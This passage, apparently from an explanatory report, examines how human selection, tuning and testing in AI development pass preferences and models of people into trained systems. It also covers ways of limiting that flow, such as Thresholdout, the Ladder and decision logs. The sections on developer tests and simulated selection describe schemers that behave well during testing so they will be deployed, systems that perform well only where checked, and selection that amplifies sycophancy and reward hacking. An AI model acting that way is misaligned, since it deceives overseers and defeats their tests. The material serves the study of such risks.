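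The developer could instead include the test in training and penalise the system for failing. MacDermott assumes that only a small change to the weights separates a misaligned system that fails from a misaligned one that passes. Training would then probably make that small change, and the chance that a passing system is aligned would stay near 10 per cent. He compares the developer to someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a phrase works fairly well, but advertising the phrase and the prize in advance attracts people who look up the answer.

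This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that the outer loop is less worrying, though real development falls between the two cases. MacDermott notes that engineers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which makes it easier to overfit to the test. The benefit of selection also depends on how often training produces an aligned system. If 1 per cent of runs did so, and aligned systems were twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection would raise the chance of getting an aligned system to about 2 per cent.

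A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* (2025), objects that training on a test can also make aligned systems more common. If training raised the share of aligned systems from 10 to 60 per cent but made every system pass, the test would be useless, but the developer would still have a better chance of getting an aligned system than MacDermott's 50 per cent. The reply also doubts that the runs would be independent, since they would come from the same research community and might differ only in a few hyperparameters. Each failure would then be evidence that the remaining ideas are bad too.

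### Preferences and models of people

Worries about human influence through the outer loop combine three claims that need separate evidence. The outer loop might pass on a preference, favour systems that already model people, or create such models in systems that had none. The table lists what would have to be true for each claim.

| Claim | Board-game player | Theorem prover | System whose designs people must approve |
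|---|---|---|---|
| The outer loop passes on a preference | People choose the reward, or keep a version for its style | People choose the theorems, or keep the version with the most readable proofs | Approval depends partly on taste |
| The outer loop favours systems that model people | Some versions model people, and this helps them win games or votes | Some versions model people, and this helps them satisfy readers or guess what problem-setters had in mind | Some versions model the judges, and this wins them more approval |
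| The outer loop creates models of people | Changes between versions gradually build such a model, and each step improves the score | The same, with scores that depend on people's reactions or habits | The same, with enough information about the judges reaching the system |

People pass on a preference whenever they choose between candidates based on a difference they care about. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) argues that even choosing which examples a language model trains on can change how often it refuses requests or flatters users. Those training examples are direct data, but engineers who keep the more aggressive of two Go programs pass on a preference in much the same way.

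The outer loop favours systems that model people only if the candidates differ in how well they model people and doing it better improves their chances of selection. Modelling people gives no advantage in a contest between self-taught Go programs when software counts the wins. Nor can it help a theorem prover get an invalid proof accepted if a formal checker verifies every step. But the choice of problems still reveals a little about people, so a prover could benefit from learning that competition problems tend to have neat solutions. An AI system that designs transit would often benefit from knowing the judges' habits.

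Some evidence for this kind of favouring comes from language models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested best-of-n selection by a separate reward model, followed by further training on the chosen answers, in four language models with various deliberately introduced flaws. Each combination was run five times. Selection systematically increased sycophancy. It reduced reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, in 13 of 20 runs, but chance could easily explain that result. Selection can therefore amplify an existing tendency to please people. These models had already learned about people from human text, so the experiment can't show whether selection would create that tendency in a self-taught program.

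Creating a human model is much harder. Fifty rounds of selection among eight candidates provide at most 150 bits of information. A formula that predicted a panel's reactions from 20 features of a design would need 133 bits, with each weight accurate to one part in a hundred. Selection could therefore supply a crude formula for the panel's taste, but only if nearly all of those bits went into it. A more detailed model would need information from somewhere else. A transit designer might get it from passenger records, which are direct data, or from simulated passengers whose behaviour the engineers wrote. An ordinary Go simulator provides no such information.

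### What avoiding human models gives up

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with Garrabrant about how much effort to put into this approach. In a 2021 conversation, Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and less on whether people provide the feedback. A physics system needs to know little about people however its developers train it, while a sales system needs to know a lot. He favoured steering AI towards tasks like physics and engineering, but thought this was largely separate from the choice of training method.

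Shah's main objection is that avoiding human models gives up useful oversight. If developers give feedback on how a system reaches its results, as well as on the results themselves, they might correct dangerous reasoning that happens to produce good answers. During the conversation, Shah came to accept Garrabrant's point that feedback on the process also contains a lot of information about people. He guessed that such feedback might increase the amount of this information tenfold for a physics system and by only about 1 per cent for a marketing system, though he said he had made up the tenfold figure.

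Garrabrant thought the two approaches had different risks and wasn't sure which was safer. A system without guidance from people might learn to reason in ways that nobody understands, while guidance might leave developers unable to tell honest reasoning about people from attempts to manipulate them. The difficulty of telling these apart had by then become his main reason for avoiding human models. He expected it to be easier to check whether a system was thinking about people at all than to check whether its thoughts about them were harmless.

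The same trade-off applies in the outer loop. Engineers who look only at win rates pass on less of their own judgment, but they may miss a problem that is obvious to someone watching. OpenAI's testers, for example, sensed something wrong with the GPT-4o update even though its scores looked good. Garrabrant wasn't very worried about information that enters a system because its designers took inspiration from how people think, and much of what AlphaGo Zero's engineers contributed is even more remote from human psychology.

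Avoiding human models also gives up information about what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that written objectives usually leave out things people care about, and that it is unclear how to use a system without human models well. An AI system that designed transit routes to minimise travel time might send passengers through stations they were afraid to use at night. Shah thought that an approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that avoided human models. He mostly accepted that a science system somewhat more capable than people would be safer if it knew little about them. He was less confident about far more capable systems, because one that sought more resources could quickly learn about people.

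### Developer tests and hidden motives

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give a more detailed account of how testing might favour systems that model people. They treat an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training or developers to keep that pattern. The patterns an AI ends up with also depend on which ones were likely to form, much as the audit's results depended on the pool of designs.

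Their example is a programming system whose reward combines the number of tests its code passes with a score from a reward model. Three types of motivation could all produce the highest reward:

- A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or influence over the AI's later behaviour, as its goal.
- A schemer wants something that lasts beyond training, such as long-term power, and behaves well so that developers will keep it.
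- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the reward model in another.

Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to predict behaviour, without claiming that the network contains a separate part for each goal. They also don't expect real systems to reach the highest possible reward, so intended motives could survive even if others would score better.

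Before releasing a trained system, developers examine its behaviour, perhaps inspect its internal workings, and change the training if they dislike what they find. One possible check is an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. A system that seeks only reward will accept, even if it knows that developers will then try to remove this tendency. A schemer, which wants to reach deployment, has a reason to refuse. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore see repeated testing as useful against reward-seekers but risky if developers can't reliably identify schemers. Repeated changes to the training might also teach a system to behave well only in tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this may have happened to some extent with Anthropic's language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

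Suppose that, of 100 versions, 60 have the intended motives, 30 seek reward and 10 scheme. If testing rejects 5 per cent of the intended versions, 90 per cent of the reward-seekers and 20 per cent of the schemers, then 57 intended versions, 3 reward-seekers and 8 schemers remain. The share with unintended motives falls from 40 to 16 per cent, so testing was worthwhile. But schemers rise from a quarter of the versions with unintended motives to nearly three quarters, and from 10 to 12 per cent of all versions.

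A schemer needs to know that someone may reject it and what that person is likely to notice. A program trained only on Go positions has no obvious way to learn this, so almost none of these programs should start out as schemers. A general system for designing cities might learn it from its task, but could still fail if it couldn't tell a test from real use. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) identifies a more immediate danger in systems that try to perform well only where someone can check, and adds that their motives may change after deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris consider it somewhat plausible that early accidents in training mostly determine an AI's motives, which would make the behavioural selection model less useful.

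### A simulation of successive generations

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explored what repeated selection might do to a whole population of models. The models in the simulation are lists of beliefs. Each belief has a true value, which may be good or bad, and an alignment signal, which affects how well the model does on a test. A deceptive belief has a negative value and a positive signal. The simulation works in four steps:

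1. It draws beliefs at random and gives some to each model.
2. Test questions activate some of these beliefs, and the model's score is a weighted average of their signals.
3. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. A setting called β controls how strongly the score affects their chances.
4. Each new model copies its parent's beliefs. In some versions of the simulation, random mutations replace a few of them.

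In the simplest version, values and signals follow normal distributions with a correlation ρ. Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This gives 25 per cent when the test is unrelated to true value and about 10 per cent when ρ is 0.8. Eicher ran each combination of settings 50 times. As ρ rose from 0 to 1, the final share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35 per cent to zero. Changing β mainly affected how quickly the population settled, and the final share stayed between 19 and 21 per cent. This fits the example of the 1,000 designs, in which the quality of the candidates and the audit mattered more than the amount of selection.

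Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters, which he called benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32 per cent of the final population. When it supplied half, they made up 55 per cent. Eicher finds the rise from 10 to 32 per cent troubling, but the two figures measure different things. The first counts every belief drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the second counts every belief with a negative value and a positive signal, some of which could have come from the neutral cluster. Selection therefore caused only part of the apparent increase, possibly a small part.

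Mutation made stronger selection more effective at raising test scores. At the highest β, the average score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. As scores rose, true value fell slightly, from −0.058 at the lowest β to −0.083 at the highest. That drop is small, given that single runs in the three-cluster version without mutation typically differed from their average by about 0.125. Still, repeated selection with new variation can improve a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

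The last version tested several remedies:

| Change | Effect on test score | Effect on true value | Effect on share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs | No clear effect | −0.060 | – |
| Evaluators who get better at recognising true value | −0.101 | +0.048, borderline | −4.4 points |
| Both, together with mutation | No clear effect | +0.122 | −8.7 points |

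Eicher concludes that no single change was enough and that the changes worked best together. But he didn't test them in pairs, so the improvement might have come from just two of them.

The simulation contains no neural networks and no human judges. Its beliefs act independently, their values are mostly fixed from the start, and all its evaluators judge in the same way. Eicher chose how common deceptive beliefs were and how well the test could detect them, which largely determined the results. To apply the simulation to a self-taught Go program, researchers would first have to find out how often such a program learns something that raises its test score but makes it worse at Go.

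## Automating, limiting and recording the outer loop

If selection can favour systems that please their judges, one response is to give the judges fewer choices. Software can design the learning algorithm, developers can use the same settings for every task, and tests can reveal less about each version. People still make some decisions in each case, so it also helps to record those decisions so that someone can count them.

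### Learning the learning rule

Tuning software such as population-based training changes numbers in an algorithm that people wrote. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, searched for the whole algorithm. It started with empty programs, changed them at random using basic mathematical operations, and kept those that learned best on small image-classification tasks. It rediscovered simple neural networks trained by gradient descent. People chose the operations and the tasks, and the images and their human-assigned labels came from CIFAR-10.

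*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also from 2020, did something similar for learning from rewards. Its rule learned on simple tasks such as grid worlds and then transferred to Atari games. A much larger successor, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project's web page, describe the method:

1. A neural network called the meta-network takes the place of the usual learning equations. It reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and returns targets for the agent to move towards. Its weights start at random, so at first it teaches nothing useful.
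2. Many agents learn at once, each in its own environment, and all of them use the same meta-network.
3. Software estimates how well the agents perform and calculates how to change the meta-network so that agents taught by it would earn more reward.
4. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

Agents also make some predictions with no preassigned meaning, so the meta-network can learn how to use them. Some of these turned out to anticipate large rewards.

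The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it on two collections outside its training set: ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional spaces. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three other environments, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that it improved as they added more environments and more varied ones.

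*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), an independent audit that compared Disco103 with DQN and other methods, found more mixed results on small tasks. Disco103 had a higher normalised score than DQN in a continuous ball-and-paddle game (0.94 to 0.77), but DQN led in a tracking task (0.96 to 0.73). Luo also reversed the controls midway through a simple catching game. Disco103 seemed to recover far better, with an average lead of 0.52, but when DQN's store of past experience had the same capacity as Disco103's, DQN led by 0.09. The size of that store is the kind of setting people pick without much thought, and here it determined which method looked more adaptable.

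DiscoRL therefore removes human judgment from the learning rule, which engineers would otherwise have worked out by trial and error. People still chose the environments, what the meta-network could read and change, and reward as the measure of success. The environments may matter most, because a rule trained on them could pick up whatever they have in common, such as how long an agent usually waits for a reward. People designed all 103 of them, 57 as Atari games for human players and 46 as tests for AI programs.

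### Random worlds instead of human games

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to do without the human games. Each of his environments is a random neural network. Its state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions, and an episode lasts 128 steps. Half the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches that of a second random network, and the other half is a third random network's score for the resulting state.

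An agent would learn nothing in many such worlds, so Gaspard screened them. He trained two DQN-style learners on each candidate and kept it only if both clearly beat simple strategies such as always repeating one action. He took 16 of the first 48 worlds that passed. He chose eight for the largest gains over the simple strategies and drew the other eight at random, four of them from a group of five worlds in which the learners had also beaten the second network's strategy.

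Gaspard trained the meta-network on these 16 worlds for 224.8 million steps, then compared it with its untrained starting point on those worlds, four new ones and six human-designed games. The trained network did better on all 26, so training on random worlds can evidently improve a learning rule. DQN still beat it on 25 of the 26, and Disco103 beat it on five of the six human-designed games. Results also varied a lot between agents. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, well below the untrained rule's average of 150. Gaspard had the resources for only one training run, which isn't enough to show how reliably the method works.

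Choosing 16 worlds out of 48 can carry up to 41 bits, but Gaspard's rule based the selection on scores and random draws, so hardly any of those bits reflect his taste in worlds. His judgment went into the generator, the form of the reward and the screening test. The test may also reflect some older human judgment, because a world had to suit a DQN-style learner to pass, and people designed DQN.

### One configuration for every task

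Developers can also reuse the same settings instead of tuning them for each task. AlphaZero used the same settings in three board games. DreamerV3 learns to predict what will happen next and practises inside its own predictions. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied it with one set of hyperparameters to more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft.

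Settings usually need changing because rewards and other signals differ so much in size between tasks. DreamerV3 deals with this by rescaling them automatically, for instance with

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, so a thousandfold difference becomes a tenfold one. The program also rescales its total rewards by their range, so that one setting for exploration can work everywhere.

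A setting copied unchanged can't carry new information about the domain it moves to. Let C₁ be the settings from the earlier domains, C₂ the settings in the new one, and J₂ whatever the engineers come to think after seeing results there. Then

I(J₂;C₂|C₁) ≤ H(C₂|C₁) = 0

because anyone who knows C₁ already knows C₂. This holds only if the engineers would have kept the settings whatever happened. If they would have retuned after a bad result, keeping them is a choice between two options and can carry up to 1 bit.

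DreamerV3 meets this condition best in Minecraft, where training takes so long that extensive tuning would have been difficult. With its default settings, it found diamonds in all ten training runs. Earlier programs had done so only with human data or a specially designed series of lessons. The argument is weaker in the other domains because Hafner and colleagues had tried other ways of rescaling and found no settings that kept them stable across domains. The finished configuration therefore contains some information about the tasks used to evaluate it.

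They also chose a few settings for each benchmark. They set the replay ratio, which controls how much the program trains on each piece of experience, to suit the number of steps allowed. If they picked from eight values for each of the eight domains, their choices of ratio contained at most 24 bits of information, mostly about computing budgets. The program normally played in 16 copies of an environment at once, but it used 64 for Minecraft and one for two of the benchmarks.

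The researchers also adapted Minecraft itself. They gave the program a competition's list of actions, which includes ready-made crafting commands. They made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because a program that acts partly at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps. These changes made the game easier to learn, but they aren't counted as hyperparameters.

### Tests that reveal less

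When engineers do keep tuning, the test can tell them less. Suppose a team is building a program to solve mazes, with 10,000 mazes for training and 10,000 held back for testing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which stands between the team and the test:

1. The team sets a threshold, such as 2 percentage points, and a budget for the number of times the test may reveal a score.
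2. For each new version, software compares its training score with its test score.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, after the software adds a little random noise to it, the reply is just the training score. The team knew that already, so it learns only that the two scores are close, which is at most 1 bit.
4. If the gap is larger, the reply is the test score plus some noise, and the budget falls by one.
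5. When the budget runs out, the test stops answering.

The noise hides the results on individual mazes. If two versions get different results on only one test maze, their exact scores differ by 0.01 points, which is enough to show whether the change helped. If the noise is typically half a point and comes from the Laplace distribution that Dwork and colleagues use, the result on that maze makes any reply at most 2 per cent more or less likely.

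The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed for machine-learning competitions, reports only clear improvements. If a new version beats the best reported score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. Here is how the two methods would answer for five invented versions, with a threshold of 2 points for Thresholdout and a step of 1 point for the Ladder:

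| Version | Training score | Test score | Thresholdout's reply | Ladder's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.1 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 69 |
| B | 71.0 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 69 |
| C | 72.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 71 |
| D | 78.0 | 71.9 | 72.4 | 71 |
| E | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 71 |

Thresholdout uses one unit of the budget to show that D has overfitted its training mazes. The Ladder doesn't reveal whether B was slightly better or much worse than A, so the team can't act on small differences that may be due to luck.

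Blum and Hardt prove that t submissions to the Ladder reveal at most

(1/η + 2) log2(4t/η)

bits, where η is the step as a fraction of the full scale. To reconstruct every reply, one needs to know only which submissions set a new best and what the new scores were. There can't be many of these, because a score that rises by at least η each time soon reaches the top. With steps of 1 point, 1,000 submissions reveal at most about 1,900 bits, against 13,300 for exact scores on 10,000 mazes. For 10,000 submissions the limits are about 2,200 and 133,000.

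The restriction seems to do competitors little harm. Blum and Hardt reran a competition from the website Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. They also attacked both scoring systems with random guesses combined by majority vote, as in Smith's example. The attack badly inflated the ordinary score but changed the Ladder's score no more than chance would.

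A team can weaken this protection by requesting scores through several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Eight engineers, each using a separate Ladder, would need about eight times as many mazes as one engineer for the same accuracy.

The order of the protections can matter too. Limiting the bits and adding noise work together in any order if the noise gives a strict guarantee, as Thresholdout's can. Many methods use a looser guarantee that may fail with a small probability. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, show that the noisy step then has to come first. They constructed a case in which a short answer followed by a noisy one, each safe on its own, reveals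 the entire data set. An ordinary team is unlikely to do this by accident.

Thresholdout and the Ladder limit what a team learns from a test. If a panel of people supplied the scores, these methods would also limit how much the panel's taste could influence the design through those scores. Neither method limits the engineers' own ideas, since an engineer can submit any design.

### Choosing at random among versions that pass

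A team can keep engineers from favouring a version whose style they like by setting a pass mark and having software pick at random from the versions that pass. This also reduces overfitting, as Russo and Zou showed for random choice among the top candidates. But the team gets a typical passing version instead of the best one.

The team has to set the pass mark before anyone sees the candidates. Otherwise, an engineer whose favourite has the top score can set the mark high enough that only the favourite passes. The draw also has to be final. An engineer who can run it up to eight times and keep any one of the results regains up to 3 bits of choice.

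### A log of decisions

The estimates for AlphaGo Zero needed a lot of guesswork because its developers published no list of their decisions. A team that kept one could calculate a ceiling directly:

ceiling = Σ log2 Nᵢ + Σ Lⱼ

Nᵢ is the number of options in the i-th choice from a list, and Lⱼ is the length in bits of the j-th change that someone wrote freely. A short log might look like this:

| Decision | What the log records | Ceiling (bits) |
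|---|---|---|
| Choose a learning rate | A list of 8 values | 3 |
| Review a run daily for 30 days and decide when to stop | 30 possible stopping days, or no early stop | 5 |
| Keep one of 16 finished runs | The 16 runs | 4 |
| Add a penalty after watching the program play | 300 characters, at 1 bit each | 300 |
| Total | | 312 |

The freely written change accounts for nearly all of the total. If the team had listed 16 possible penalties before the run, choosing one would have carried at most 4 bits, and the total would have been 16 bits. The list would still reflect human judgment, but nobody could have written it in reaction to this program's behaviour.

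The log has to include decisions to change nothing, because an engineer who inspects a run and leaves it alone has also made a choice. OpenAI, for example, published a list of about 25 changes to its Dota 2 program, but the list leaves out the occasions when the engineers looked and did nothing.

Limiting the number of human decisions can greatly reduce the maximum information they carry. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions by a fixed rule, and engineers may overrule each one with any of eight alternatives. Without a limit, the engineers' decisions can carry up to 3,170 bits. If they may overrule the software at most five times, the maximum falls to 58 bits, with 43 for when they stepped in and 15 for what they chose. Unlike a complete ban on intervention, this limit would still let them respond to an emergency.

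A short record also makes the final test more trustworthy. Dwork and colleagues note that if the results of earlier analyses fit in k bits, at most 2ᵏ different histories could have led to the next analysis. The chance that this analysis misleads is therefore at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on fresh data. If that chance is one in a million on fresh data, 10 bits of history raise it to at most about one in a thousand, but with 20 bits the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

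### Language models as tuners

Developers increasingly give the engineer's part of the outer loop to language models. In the Bilevel Autoresearch experiment, for example, a language model tuned a training program's settings. Google DeepMind has gone further with AlphaEvolve, a language-model system that writes and improves code. DAIR.AI's summary *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that AlphaEvolve found new learning algorithms for games with hidden information, and that these algorithms beat the best existing ones.

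Language models have learned from human text that includes papers and programs about machine learning. When a language model writes code for a system trained purely by self-play, that code can therefore carry human assumptions. *DiscoGen* (2026) shows how specific such assumptions can be. It includes instructions, refined by an automatic system using results on Atari games, for developing a learning algorithm. They recommend between 128 and 192 units in the hidden layer, warn against 256, and give a narrow range for a setting that controls how credit for a reward spreads over earlier actions. Some of this advice came from the Atari results, but the terms and the choice of settings to discuss probably came from the human literature.

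Gaspard's project is a small example of this. He set out to replace human-designed games with random ones, and acknowledges that generative AI tools helped write the software and run the experiments. He doesn't test whether different tools, or none, would have led to a different rule.

The limits in bits apply equally to a language model and an engineer. If the model writes code freely, the limit is set by the length of the code, and a model can write far more than a person. A thousand edits of 800 characters each could carry up to 800,000 bits at 1 bit per character, about ninety times the high estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Retraining from random weights at the end would help, as it did with OpenAI's Rerun, because only the final code could then affect the result. If that code had 10,000 characters, the limit would fall to 10,000 bits.

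Most of those bits would probably concern engineering conventions, which matter little for safety. A bigger worry is that a language model asked to improve a simulated robot might add a penalty for movements that look unnatural to people, simply because programmers often do. The model also encodes a lot of information about what impresses reviewers, so if engineers keep the changes they find convincing, they may favour code that reads well over code that works.

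The experiment with eight judges could measure how much of this reaches the weights. Researchers could replace the judges with copies of one language model, each given extra training on different human writing, such as books that praise cautious play or early attacks. Each copy would tune the same self-play program, and an observer would try to identify which copy had tuned each finished program from its games. The copies would differ only in what they had read, so if the observer did better than chance, some of that reading must have influenced the finished programs.
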